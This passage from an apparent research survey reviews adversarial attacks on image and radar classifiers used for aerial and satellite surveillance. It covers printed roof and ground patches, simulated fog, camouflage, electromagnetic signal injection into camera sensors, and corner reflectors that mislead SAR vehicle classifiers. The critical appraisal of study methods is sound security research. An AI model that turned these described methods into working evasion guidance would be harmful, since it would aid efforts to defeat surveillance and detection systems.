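The mixing formula also does not quite match real fog, in which path radiance increases as transmission falls. FogFool blocks 60% of the scene everywhere and varies only the added light. Where the mask is dark, the simulated fog would hide the ground but hardly brighten it, more like smoke. An optimiser constrained to link the two effects would have less freedom, and its success rate might be lower.

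The results are still useful because they show that classifiers with over 90% accuracy on clear images can fail on patterns that look like haze. An intruder with access to the files could exploit that today. The designers say the haze looks natural, but this is their own impression of the examples.

### Weather as an attack and as a nuisance

FogFool's designers review several earlier attacks. Tang and colleagues simulated snow, fog, shadows and sun flares to attack object detectors in aerial images. Ma and colleagues drew clouds with Perlin noise and refined them by querying the classifier, though they could not choose which wrong label the classifier would give. Sun and colleagues, mainly interested in defence, added adversarial cloud to images in which a model looks for the most prominent objects.

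FogFool criticises the simulated weather in Tang's attack for artificial shapes such as circles and triangles, and the clouds in Sun's attack for visible noise. FogFool proposes a rival method, so its criticism isn't neutral. Still, it suggests that an attack designed to look like weather doesn't necessarily look natural.

Disturbances without an attacker, such as weather, give a baseline for all of these attacks. Mei and colleagues built a benchmark that tests 23 classifiers on 10,000 aerial images, and 20 object detectors on images containing more than 188,000 marked objects. They added simulated rain, snow, fog and four kinds of sensor-like noise to the images, each at five strengths. Random noise harmed the classifiers most. Random noise and isolated black and white pixels harmed the object detectors most, while rain, snow and fog had comparatively little effect on them.

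This ranking is rough, because level-three fog and level-three noise don't change an image by the same amount. But it fits the FogFool result for ordinary fog. Models mostly still work under simulated weather unless someone has optimised it to fool them.

Mei and colleagues also ran five digital attacks on the 23 classifiers. With full access to the model (the white-box setting), AutoAttack reduced every classifier's accuracy to less than 0.05%. The single-step fast gradient sign method was far weaker. At the smallest of three perturbation sizes, most classifiers kept more than half of their accuracy in the white-box test, and the attack had almost no effect on models other than the one it was designed on. Perturbations designed on ResNet-50 transferred well to other ResNets, but transfer was poor between convolutional networks and transformers, a newer type of image model with a different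 internal structure.

The benchmark tested the same four patch methods against object detectors in software and in print. When Mei and colleagues pasted the patches into stored images, the four methods performed about equally well against most object detectors. They then printed the patches and photographed them in a 1:400 scale scene with 18 aircraft, where a method that covers the ground around the aircraft with a pattern did far better than the others. Half of the 20 object detectors found no aircraft when the attacker had designed the pattern on that same detector, a result the other three methods seldom achieved. An older patch, placed on the aircraft, lowered one object detector's average confidence from 0.996 to 0.179, but another's only to 0.752.

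The software results were almost no help in predicting which attack would work best in print. The winning pattern was arranged differently in the two tests, which may explain part of the change. Mei and Lian had also developed three of the four methods, including the winner. Even so, the result is a good reason not to use software scores to predict physical success.

### Camouflage in a rendered street

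Pasting a flat patch into a picture ignores the object's shape and lighting, both of which a renderer can include. Lian and colleagues built PADetBench on CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on a commercial game engine. They wrapped each attack pattern around a 3D model of a vehicle or a person, and the engine calculated the perspective, light and shadows. The scenes are streets seen from nearby, not satellite images, so the results are weak evidence of how often an attack would work from orbit, and the benchmark is more useful for its method.

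A simulator can test every pattern under exactly the same sunlight and camera position, which a field trial can't do. Lian and colleagues used one to make 7,200 images for each attack, combining three objects, ten weather conditions, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations. They tested 48 object detectors and measured an attack's success rate as the relative drop in the detector's score. Some attacks on vehicles had success rates above 70%, while others did not reach 20%.

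Lian and colleagues also tested random noise in place of a designed pattern, which separates the effect of the design from that of an unusual surface. The table shows the share of vehicles that five of the object detectors found. ACTIVE is one of the strongest camouflage methods in the benchmark.

| Object detector | No pattern | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% |
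| DETR | 74.6% | 32.8% | 23.2% |
| ATSS | 97.3% | 80.8% | 51.8% |
| DAB-DETR | 98.0% | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

ACTIVE cuts Faster R-CNN's score by 68%, but random noise alone (the middle column) cuts it by 43%, so well over half of the drop needs no adversarial design. For DETR, noise accounts for an even larger share of the drop. The design matters more against ATSS, where ACTIVE does nearly three times as much damage as noise. DAB-DETR found slightly more vehicles under ACTIVE than under noise, and YOLOv5 was almost unaffected by either. Comparing camouflage only with a clean vehicle can therefore badly overstate the optimisation's effect.

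The attacks also did worse in PADetBench than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues attribute this to their newer object detectors and more varied conditions. To check the effect of the conditions, they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant cameras from a test on YOLOv7, and several attacks became notably more effective. Testing an attack only in clear daylight at close range will therefore give a higher success rate, which is accurate but applies only to those conditions.

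Even this simulator leaves out the printer, the paint and the real camera. Lian and colleagues show readers a set of pictures, all of them simulated, and ask which ones are simulated. The realism is impressive, but a picture that convinces a person may still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a model.

Attacks meant to hide people were weaker than those on vehicles, and most had success rates below 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that many of these patterns are flat designs for a frontal view, so they work less well when the camera moves around the person. Some success rates were negative because the object detector found people more easily with the pattern than without it. Lian and colleagues think the eye-catching pattern may have drawn more attention than the person wearing it.

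## Field trials with printed patterns

Most early researchers who printed adversarial patterns worked at ground level, with faces, pedestrians and road signs. Du, Chen and colleagues were among the first to put printed patterns on real cars and film them from above, in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021).

A year earlier, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (den Hollander et al., 2020) presented patches designed to hide vehicles from an aerial object detector. Shrestha and colleagues report that the patches worked less well from further away. According to Du and colleagues, however, den Hollander's team never printed the patches, so this was another software test.

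### Three cars, a balcony and a drone

Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a widely used object detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. YOLOv3 calculates an objectness score between 0 and 1 for every box that might contain an object. They had full access to the model and optimised the pattern to lower the highest objectness score in each picture, with penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes. During optimisation, they randomly varied the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast.

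They made two kinds of pattern. One was a sheet for the car's roof, 1.19 by 0.84 metres (A0 size). The other was a set of three strips to lay on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The strips require no change to the car, and a driver can park between them.

The researchers filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and used a drone at 60 metres to film a car park with about 400 spaces. They had designed the patterns for each site using earlier pictures of it, 780 of the street and 500 of the car park. They printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed a grey, a white and a blue car with and without them.

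To measure the effect outdoors, they calculated an objectness score ratio for each car:

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{mean score with the pattern}}{\text{mean score without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the pattern had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means the model hardly responds to the car. All columns are for stationary cars except the one for moving cars, which combines results from sun and shade.

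| Site and car | Roof sheet, sun | Roof sheet, shade | Roof sheet, moving | Ground strips, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
| Street, white | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Car park, grey | 0.509 | – | – | – |
| Car park, white | 0.746 | – | – | – |
| Car park, blue | – | 0.208 | – | – |

Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the model reports anything above 0.5. A ratio of 0.25 would bring the car down to about 0.23, and the model would miss it. At a ratio of 0.75 the car would still score 0.67, and the model would find it. By this yardstick the roof sheet worked well in the street. In the car park it worked on the blue car, was borderline on the grey one and failed on the white one. The blue car stood in the shade and had scored lower than the others even without a pattern. (Du and colleagues put the reductions at 25% to 85%, but the largest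 one in their table is 80%.)

A bigger problem is that Du and colleagues compared the optimised patterns outdoors only with bare cars. In software, they compared them with random patterns of the same size. On the street pictures, a random roof sheet lowered the objectness scores by 29% on average and the optimised sheet by 71%. On the car park pictures, the reductions were 51% and 88%.

In the car park, the white car lost 25% of its score and the grey car lost 49%. A random pattern had removed at least as much in software, so these two results are no evidence that the design mattered. The street results are much better evidence because every roof sheet removed at least 66%, more than twice what the random sheet removed in software. A printed sheet with a random pattern would have directly tested whether the design mattered.

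The frame count also overstates the size of the trial. The 7,351 frames come from less than five minutes of video, recorded at 25 frames a second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The effective sample is three cars in eleven combinations of site, pattern and conditions. The street footage lasts only about 21 seconds without patterns and about three minutes with them, so some of the difference in scores could come from changes in light or position.

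### On the roof or on the ground

In the street pictures the ground strips had beaten the roof sheet in software, but outdoors they did worse. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, made this change of order their main finding. They optimised new patterns against YOLOv3, using pictures of the same street, and added a version with strips on only two sides of the car. They measured success in software with the average objectness reduction rate, which Du and colleagues had introduced:

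$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_k-\tilde{s}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of cars, $s_k$ is the score of car $k$ in the original picture, and $\tilde{s}_k$ is its score after software has pasted in the pattern. The calculation needs two pictures that are identical except for the pattern. Nobody can take such a pair outdoors with a moving camera and changing light, so the outdoor ratio compares the averages of separate videos. A strong attack has a high reduction rate but a low outdoor ratio.

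The table gives Woo and Lee's software results. Its last column shows the model's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cars and false alarms.

| Pattern | Objectness reduction | Reduction by a random pattern | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.2% |
| Roof sheet | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% |
| Strips on three sides | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% |
| Strips on two sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% |

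Woo and Lee's outdoor results come from an earlier paper by Du and colleagues. Woo and Lee describe the filming as part of their own study, but they credit Du and colleagues in their table, and all eleven ratios and both frame totals match the earlier paper. The range they quote for the roof sheet, 0.197 to 0.343, comes from Du and colleagues' street tests. So Woo and Lee repeated the software half of the experiment, and only one outdoor trial supports the change of order.

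Subtracting the ratio from 1 puts the outdoor results on roughly the same scale as the software results. In the street, the roof sheet lowered a car's score by 66% to 80%, about as much as in software. The strips lowered the grey car's score by 57% and the white car's by 25%, compared with 81% in Du and colleagues' software test.

Woo and Lee suggest that the effect of a pattern on the ground depends on its exact position relative to the car. That position is always correct in software. Outdoors, small placement errors, partial obstruction and changes of viewpoint disturb the pattern, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. An easy test would be to shift the strips slightly in software and measure how much of the effect remains.

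The strips' shape may matter as well. They cover nearly twice the area of the roof sheet but are only 20 centimetres wide, so blur mixes more of the pattern with the road beside it. The strips were also measured outdoors only twice, once for each car. The roof sheet did better both times under matching conditions, which is suggestive but weak evidence for a general rule.

Even the strips' lead in software depends on the measure. In Woo and Lee's software test, the model's accuracy fell to 6.0% with the roof sheet and 7.5% with the strips, so the roof sheet was slightly more effective by that measure. Du and colleagues had found the strips more effective on a similar measure, so the two designs were probably close in effectiveness from the start.

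By contrast, in the 1:400 aircraft scene that Mei and colleagues photographed, a pattern on the surrounding ground worked far better than patches on the aircraft. The pattern covered the ground instead of outlining the target with thin strips, and the extra area may explain its success. But at this scale, ten centimetres of printed paper represent 40 metres of painted ground. Woo and Lee mention a method by Li and colleagues (2025) that looks for background patches with the best balance between size and effect.

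### Training for weather and smoothness

Du and colleagues found that simulating rain or fog while designing a pattern made it weaker, even when they tested it on pictures with simulated weather. In those street pictures, a roof sheet designed with weather lowered the scores by 56%, compared with 62% for one designed without it. They therefore printed only patterns designed without weather.

Woo and Lee reach the same conclusion from their objectness figures, but their accuracy figures contradict it. In all six comparisons, patterns designed with simulated weather reduced the model's accuracy more than patterns designed without it. For the roof sheet, accuracy fell to 4.1% when the design included simulated weather and to 6.0% when it did not. Neither paper reports outdoor results for a pattern designed with simulated weather, so it is unclear whether including it helps.

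Smoothness has a clearer effect, at least in software. Woo and Lee varied the weight of the penalty on abrupt changes in the ground strips. Without the penalty, the strips lowered objectness by 33%. With a weight of 1 they lowered it by 81%, and with a weight of 40, which makes the pattern almost uniform, by 47%. A perfect optimiser would do at least as well without the penalty, because it could still choose any smooth pattern. The penalty probably helps by steering the search away from fine noise that works only on the training pictures. Designers adopted it to suit printers and cameras, but it can also make the attack stronger.

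### From 25 to 120 metres

Du and colleagues filmed from two fixed heights at two different sites, so their trial can't show how the effect changes with height. In *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang and colleagues used a small drone to test patches from a range of heights against YOLOv3 and the later YOLOv5. The printed trial contained 8,740 objects with patches for YOLOv3 and 7,540 for YOLOv5, though many are presumably repeated views of the same objects.

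The table shows the share of objects that each patch hid. In the software figures, an object counts as found if the model's confidence is at least 0.5.

| Height | YOLOv3, software | YOLOv3, printed | YOLOv5, software | YOLOv5, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–40 m | 96% | 45% | 49% | 44% |
| 45–60 m | 94% | 73% | 51% | 50% |
| 65–80 m | 95% | 60% | 57% | 50% |
| 85–100 m | 91% | 24% | 61% | 9% |
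| 105–120 m | 87% | 12% | 82% | 0% |
| All heights | 93% | 43% | 60% | 30% |

(The original table gives the printed results as 0.43, 0.09 and so on under a percentage sign. But 0.09% of 1,500 objects would be 1.35 objects, so the numbers must be fractions.)

Up to 80 metres, the software test predicted quite well how the printed patch would perform against YOLOv5. Above that, the software attack grew stronger while the printed patch grew weaker, and at the greatest heights the software attack was at its strongest and the printed patch hid nothing. Zhang and colleagues shrank the patch in software to match the height of each picture, so its smaller size in the image can't explain the difference. The cause must be something the software left out or underestimated, such as blur, haze, printing errors or the camera's own processing.

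The size of the gap depends on the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the software attack on YOLOv5 hid only 18% of the objects, because the model then also reported low-confidence detections. The threshold doesn't explain the opposite trends with height, though, because the software attack on YOLOv5 was strongest at the greatest height for every threshold.

In the software test, a random patch hid at most about 2% of the objects, so covering part of an object probably does not explain the printed patches' success rates of 50% and more at middle heights. Printed patches can apparently work against images from a low-flying drone, but they seem to lose most of their effect between 80 and 100 metres with this kind of camera.

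### A printed trial with no successes

Shrestha and colleagues, who built their printer's measured colours into the design, were stricter about controls. In simulation they paired every attack with a size-matched control, an unoptimised design of the same size on the same vehicles. They then subtracted the control's success rate:

$$\text{net success} = \text{ASR}_{\text{attack}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

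The attack success rate (ASR) counts only vehicles that the model had found without the decal. Against four object detectors, the decal designed for the real printer succeeded in 2.9% to 5.3% of cases, and the control in 1.1% to 4.9%. For FCOS, the two rates were 5.3% and 4.9%, so almost any decal of that size would have done as well. Attacks on some segmentation models had much higher success rates even after subtracting the control's rate. The highest was about 60 percentage points, but that model had found only 27% of the vehicles without the decal.

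For the printed trial, they attached the decal to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them indoors and on a driveway. Small models can stand in for real vehicles because a photograph does not record absolute size. An object's length in pixels is

$$L_{px} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $L$ the object's real length and $d$ its distance. A model at one fiftieth of full size, photographed from one fiftieth of the distance, fills the same number of pixels as the real vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, and 21 pairs corresponded to heights within the range of their simulation. RetinaNet, an object detector that they had used to design the decal, found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the decal. It also found the vehicle in all 21 with it.

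No successes in 21 attempts still leaves room for a real effect. If the decal works with probability $p$ each time, the probability of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

The corresponding rate in the simulation was 0.121, just below the bound. An attack that works 12.1% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in about one trial out of 15, which is not rare enough to rule out that rate by the usual standard. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that they did not detect transfer but can't exclude it.

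The bound overstates the strength of the evidence because the formula assumes 21 independent attempts. The pairs come from only seven arrangements of camera and vehicle, and attacks photographed in the same arrangement tend to succeed or fail together. If each arrangement counts once, the upper bound rises to about 35%, and an attack with the simulated rate would have a 40% chance of failing in all seven. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero would take on the order of 100 usable pairs.

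The decal did succeed in one pair outside the 21, lowering the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356. That pair came from the closest camera position, equivalent to a height below the simulated range. This fits the pattern that patches work better from nearby, though a single case can't establish a rate.

The trial has other limits. All the views were nearly vertical, and die-cast metal under indoor light may not look like a full-size car outdoors. The segmentation attacks, which had done best in simulation, were not tested physically because the segmentation model recognised the die-cast vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs without the decal. The result does not prove that an operator's system is safe, because only one decal failed against one object detector, and an attacker could try many decals and use the best.

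Hartnett and colleagues (2022) were also sceptical. Shrestha and colleagues report that *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* tested printed patches against models that work on overhead images, found the attack substantially harder than under the conditions of earlier studies, and concluded that the real threat may be lower than those studies suggested. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as further independent support, but that paper's outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, who present them as a success. Zhang and colleagues' results above 80 metres are better evidence of a gap between how attacks perform in software and in print.

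### One pattern for one view

Another simulation by Shrestha and colleagues helps explain why printed patterns often work poorly. They took 24 views of vehicles from directly above and optimised a separate pattern for each, with no limit on its colours or detail. Every pattern succeeded, and on average the segmentation model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. A single pattern designed to work on many vehicles from many heights succeeded in 58% of the same views, and the model lost only 6.5% of the pixels outside the covered area. With the printing limits, the single pattern's success rate was 42%.

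When pictures in research papers show a small patch hiding a whole vehicle from a detector, the pattern may work in only one view. An attacker using paint can't rely on such a pattern.

*ColorFD*, the black-box attack from 2026, puts four plain coloured squares on each aircraft. This matters for its physical test because the squares have no fine detail for a camera to lose, and anyone can cut them from coloured paper.

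ColorFD first moves a coloured square across a picture of the aircraft and records how far the model's confidence falls at each position. The most sensitive areas are usually around the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage. An evolutionary algorithm then combines arrangements with different positions and colours, tests the results on the model and keeps those that lower its confidence most. In software, this hid about 80% of 407 aircraft from the object detector YOLOv5u, while random noise hid about 3%.

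The physical test of ColorFD used paper squares stuck onto four alloy model aircraft, including versions of the Boeing 777 and the Airbus A380. The colours came out slightly wrong, and the squares were a little out of place on the curved surfaces, but YOLOv5u still missed all four aircraft.

Success on all four aircraft is encouraging for an attacker, but the sample is small. An attack that worked only 47% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on all four. The account of the test doesn't give the height or the number of images, or mention a control, such as paper squares in random places. Random noise added in software is a poor substitute for such a control, because four opaque squares hide part of a small aircraft's outline. The camera also stayed in one position, so the squares had to work in only one view, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

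### How far this is from a satellite

The trials by Du et al., Zhang et al. and Shrestha et al., and the ColorFD test, used cameras that were on a building, on a drone or near the models they photographed, and none used a camera in orbit. Du et al. nevertheless describe their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, which goes well beyond what tests at heights of 40 and 60 metres can show.

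A commercial satellite with a GSD of 0.3 metres would record their roof sheet as about 4 by 3 pixels, and the ground strips would be less than one pixel wide. A pattern would need to be nearly 11 metres wide to span as many pixels in that satellite's images as Shrestha and colleagues' 2-metre decal spans in images from a drone at 40 metres. It would also have to work when photographed through the whole atmosphere, which trials with a drone at 60 metres hardly test.

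Larger patterns are easier to see on the ground. A sheet of A0 paper on a car roof is obvious to anyone at an upstairs window, and so are strips longer than 3 metres on the road. The trials measured whether a model missed the target and did not test whether anyone noticed the pattern, but the patterns that worked were large and opaque.

An 11-metre pattern is too big for a car but fits on a warehouse roof or the ground around a parked airliner, so large targets are the more realistic case for an attack on satellite images. However, Mei and colleagues' tests of printed patterns on aircraft used only scale models, as did ColorFD's.

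## Experiments on cameras and imaging radar

The patterns in the field trials had to be large because they changed the scene itself and had to remain effective once the camera had imaged them. An attacker can also interfere with the measurement without changing the scene, by shining light into the optics, inducing a voltage in the electronics or adding echoes to a radar's recording. Ghamisi and colleagues call physical attacks less perceptible because the perturbation enters during imaging, a description that fits these attacks better than it fits a patch on a roof.

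Researchers have tested attacks on cameras and imaging radar much less often than patches. A 2022 table of physical methods by Wei and colleagues lists 46 attacks, only two of which work through the camera. Most experiments with real sensors took place on a laboratory bench, and most of the researchers were concerned with vehicles or factories.

### How a camera can carry a perturbation

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on the security of cameras in autonomous vehicles and sorts the attacks by the image-processing step at which they take effect. Satellite cameras use different hardware but process images in much the same steps.

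Some of the light entering a camera bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and lands on the wrong part of the sensor as flare. An attacker who controls a light source can use flare to put false shapes in the picture. In cameras with a movable focusing lens, sound can shake the lens and distort the image.

Each pixel in a camera's sensor can collect only so much light during an exposure. Once it is full, it records the maximum value whatever the scene contains, so a strong beam wipes out part of the picture. Many cameras also set the exposure automatically, so a bright light in one corner can make the camera darken everything else. Kühr and colleagues showed on their own test bench that high dynamic range imaging, which can merge pictures taken with different settings, reduces the damage from blinding. Some attackers in their review used infrared light, which many sensors record but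 people can't see.

During readout, the sensor converts the collected charge into numbers, and the risk of attack at this stage depends on the type of sensor. CMOS sensors, used in phones and most modern cameras, have a measuring circuit in every pixel. They often have a rolling shutter, which exposes rows of pixels at slightly different times, so flickering light can leave stripes in the image. CCD sensors, an older type still common in astronomy and some military surveillance, move each pixel's charge across the chip to a single measuring circuit, and electrical interference can add to the charge on the way.

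The raw image has only one colour per pixel, so the camera's processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It then typically removes noise, corrects the colours, resizes the picture and compresses it. Any of these steps can weaken, strengthen or reshape a perturbation. An attacker can also exploit resizing directly, by constructing an image that shows something different once software shrinks it. But two of the three resizing attacks that Kühr and colleagues review are digital, because the attacker must already have access to the files.

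### Fooling one camera and sparing another

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that an attacker can exploit image processors, which had been considered harmless and which some researchers had suggested as a defence. They designed perturbations that fooled a classifier behind one image processor but not the same classifier behind a different one.

To design such a perturbation, an attacker needs gradients, and a commercial processor doesn't provide any. Raw data goes in and a finished picture comes out. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate each processor. The imitation's pictures looked right, but its gradients were often too inaccurate for the attack. They fixed this by training it further on the images they wanted to attack, including versions with small perturbations. They then solved

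$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta), t) + \sum_i L\big(f_i(x+\delta), f_i(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the raw image, $f$ is the attacked processor followed by the classifier, and $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each $f_i$ is a different processor followed by the same classifier. The first term pushes the attacked camera towards the wrong label, and the sum keeps the other cameras' outputs where they were. Without the sum, the attack could change those outputs too.

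Tests of the method used 1,000 photographs, two commercial processors for vehicle cameras and two simple processing programs. The table shows how often the attacked camera gave the chosen wrong label and how often the other cameras gave any wrong label.

| Attacked processor | Spares others? | Chosen label on attacked processor | Errors on the other commercial processor | Errors on the two simple programs |
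|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | No | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% and 39.7% |
| Movidius Myriad 2 | Yes | 92.2% | 4.3% | 0% and 0% |
| ARM Mali C71 | No | 94.4% | 34.3% | 14.5% and 18.7% |
| ARM Mali C71 | Yes | 93.8% | 4.8% | 0% and 0% |

The spared cameras serve as a control because they received exactly the same perturbation and mostly produced correct results. The attacked camera therefore failed because of the perturbation's design, not general image degradation.

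The rows without sparing matter more for satellites because they show what happens when an attacker designs for the wrong processor. Success rates above 93% fall to error rates of 15% to 40%. The real drop is larger, because the success rates count only the label the attacker chose, while the error rates count any wrong label.

Phan and colleagues added the perturbation to the raw file after the camera had taken the picture, so their attack was digital, although they call it physical. To do the same on a satellite, an attacker would need unauthorized access to the raw files.

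In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues displayed perturbed pictures on a monitor and photographed them through two different lenses, with the same processor and classifier behind both. Perturbations made for one lens fooled the classifier in about 90% of cases, but less than 10% of them also worked through the other lens. Every lens blurs fine and coarse detail by different amounts, and the perturbations apparently relied on detail that only one lens passed on.

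They had to make the perturbation stronger to compensate for losses on the way to the sensor, as imaging physics predicts for any attack that has to pass through a camera. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the perturbation bound was about two and a half times the common 8/255. The set-up also favoured the attacker, who controlled every pixel of the scene on a bright screen directly in front of the camera. An attack of this kind on a satellite would require a perturbation covering several square kilometres of ground.

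### Electrical interference with sensors

In the lens experiment the attacker still needed to control what the camera saw. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, changed the picture with radio waves alone. Wires and circuits inside a camera act as unintended antennas, so a nearby transmitter can induce a voltage in them. The sensor can't distinguish the resulting charge from charge that came from light, and the brightness of a pixel becomes

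$$Y = \alpha(C_l + C_m)$$

where $C_l$ is the charge from light, $C_m$ the charge from interference, and $\alpha$ the camera's amplification.

Because a CCD measures its pixels one at a time, a signal that varies quickly enough can brighten individual pixels. Köhler and colleagues used this to write a conference banner into the image captured by a camera in a dark, shielded box. Both people and a commercial text-recognition service could read the banner.

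An adversarial perturbation needs more control than that. $C_m$ can't be negative, so the attacker can only brighten pixels, whereas a typical digital perturbation darkens many of them. An attacker might get around this by brightening the whole picture, some pixels more than others. Timing is a harder problem. In the threat model of Köhler and colleagues, the attacker can't see the camera's output and so doesn't know when the camera starts reading a picture. The pattern then appears at an unpredictable position, often split across two pictures and with false colours. A banner is still readable after such a shift, but a perturbation that has to line up with the object may not work.

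The tests covered distances of 3 to 50 centimetres. The disturbance generally weakened with distance, although it was stronger at 20 centimetres than at 10 because the antenna pointed at the camera from a different angle. Köhler and colleagues judged that their transmitter couldn't noticeably distort the picture from beyond 50 centimetres. They did not test a stronger transmitter, which would reach further.

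They also tried the method on two CMOS cameras, and neither was susceptible. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, later disrupted a CMOS sensor by aiming interference at the cable between it and its computer. Semi-transparent red, green and blue bands appeared across the picture. Earlier attacks on CMOS cameras had caused purple stripes by making the camera lose packets of data. The rainbow bands appeared without any such loss, so Zhang and colleagues think the signal acts on the pixels themselves, though they don't yet know how.

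They photographed 93 street scenes displayed on a screen, with and without interference, and ran six object detectors on the photos. Accuracy in the table is again mean average precision.

| Object detector | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, interference | Objects found, normal | Objects found, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 63.2% | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv8 | 79.7% | 68.4% | 75.0% | 55.5% |
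| YOLOv10 | 82.0% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| YOLO11 | 77.4% | 64.7% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 83.2% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| DETR | 72.4% | 65.7% | 74.5% | 70.2% |

The four YOLO models were small versions built for speed, and their performance dropped far more than that of the other two models. Faster R-CNN found almost as many objects as before. Zhang and colleagues didn't optimise the bands to fool any of these models, so the experiment measures how well object detectors work under an unusual disturbance. A pattern designed to fool them might do more harm, but nobody has shown that an attacker can control the bands finely enough to produce one.

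The effects of such attacks vary a lot between cameras. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors (2026)* describes them as sensitive to the sensor, its settings and the surroundings. Collecting real examples is also laborious, so Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, built software to generate them. By their analysis, the synthetic pictures are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The software is therefore useful for testing models, but it doesn't show whether a signal would get into a particular camera.

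These experiments give little support to the idea that perturbations are less noticeable when they are introduced during imaging. Interference with the CMOS sensor left coloured bands across the whole picture. Köhler and colleagues consider attacks with light suspicious and easy to catch, because a simple alarm can detect when a picture is suddenly too bright or too dark. Phan and colleagues aimed for faint perturbations, but they needed either the raw file or full control of the scene. The radio waves that interfere with a sensor can be much harder to notice than their effect on the image, since they are invisible and don't need a clear line of sight to the camera. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add that conventional digital integrity checks don't detect the change. An operator may therefore see immediately that an image is faulty without realising that someone caused the fault.

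### How radar echoes become an image

A camera records the scene directly, but a SAR processor computes its image from echoes. The radar sends out rapid pulses as it flies past the scene. An echo from a point at distance $r$ returns after $\tau = 2r/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. But one pulse can't separate two points at the same distance, one slightly ahead of the radar and one slightly behind.

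The movement of the radar separates them. As it passes a point, the distance to that point first shrinks and then grows, and it is shortest at a moment that depends on where the point lies along the flight path. The radar measures this change very precisely through the phase of the echo, its position within the wave cycle. For every point $p$ in the image, the processor calculates the distance $r_p(\eta)$ from each radar position $\eta$, and adds up the echoes after undoing the expected phase:

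$$I(p) = \left|\sum_{\eta} s\big(\eta, \tau_p(\eta)\big)\, e^{\,j4\pi r_p(\eta)/\lambda}\right|$$

Here $s$ is the recorded signal after the processor has compressed each long pulse into a short one, and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. After this correction, echoes from $p$ are in phase and add up to a bright pixel, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel out. Practical processors use faster methods that produce much the same image.

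The sum in the formula is large for any signal with the right delays and phases, whether it came from a tank, a piece of bent metal or a transmitter. A transmitter that imitates the echoes of an object at $p$ therefore creates a bright spot at $p$, even if nothing is there. A signal that doesn't match any point spreads out as a streak or a haze, which is how cruder interference appears in images from working radar satellites.

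An attacker can add a bright spot to a radar image without electronics by using a corner reflector. This consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar wave back in the direction it came from, so even a small reflector appears very bright in the image. Satellite operators routinely use corner reflectors to calibrate their instruments, so they can certainly show up in images taken from orbit. It is still an open question whether a few of them, in the right places, can make a model misidentify a vehicle.

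### Reflectors around a tank

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) tested this with both measured and simulated data. The measured data came from MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images showing ten kinds of military and other heavy vehicles from many directions. The reflectors, about 30 centimetres across, were simulated. A program calculated each reflector's echo from the physics of its plates, passed it through a standard SAR processor and added the result to the measured image.

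An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the positions and angles that caused the most errors in the classifier AConvNet, which identified the vehicles with 99.6% accuracy when there were no reflectors. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction, but Lemeire and colleagues looked for one arrangement that works from all directions. A corner reflector covers about a quarter of the compass, so with four of them the radar usually detects only one at a time.

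| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the radar's direction | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3 | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4 | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8 | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1 | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1 | Exact direction | Up to 99.2% |

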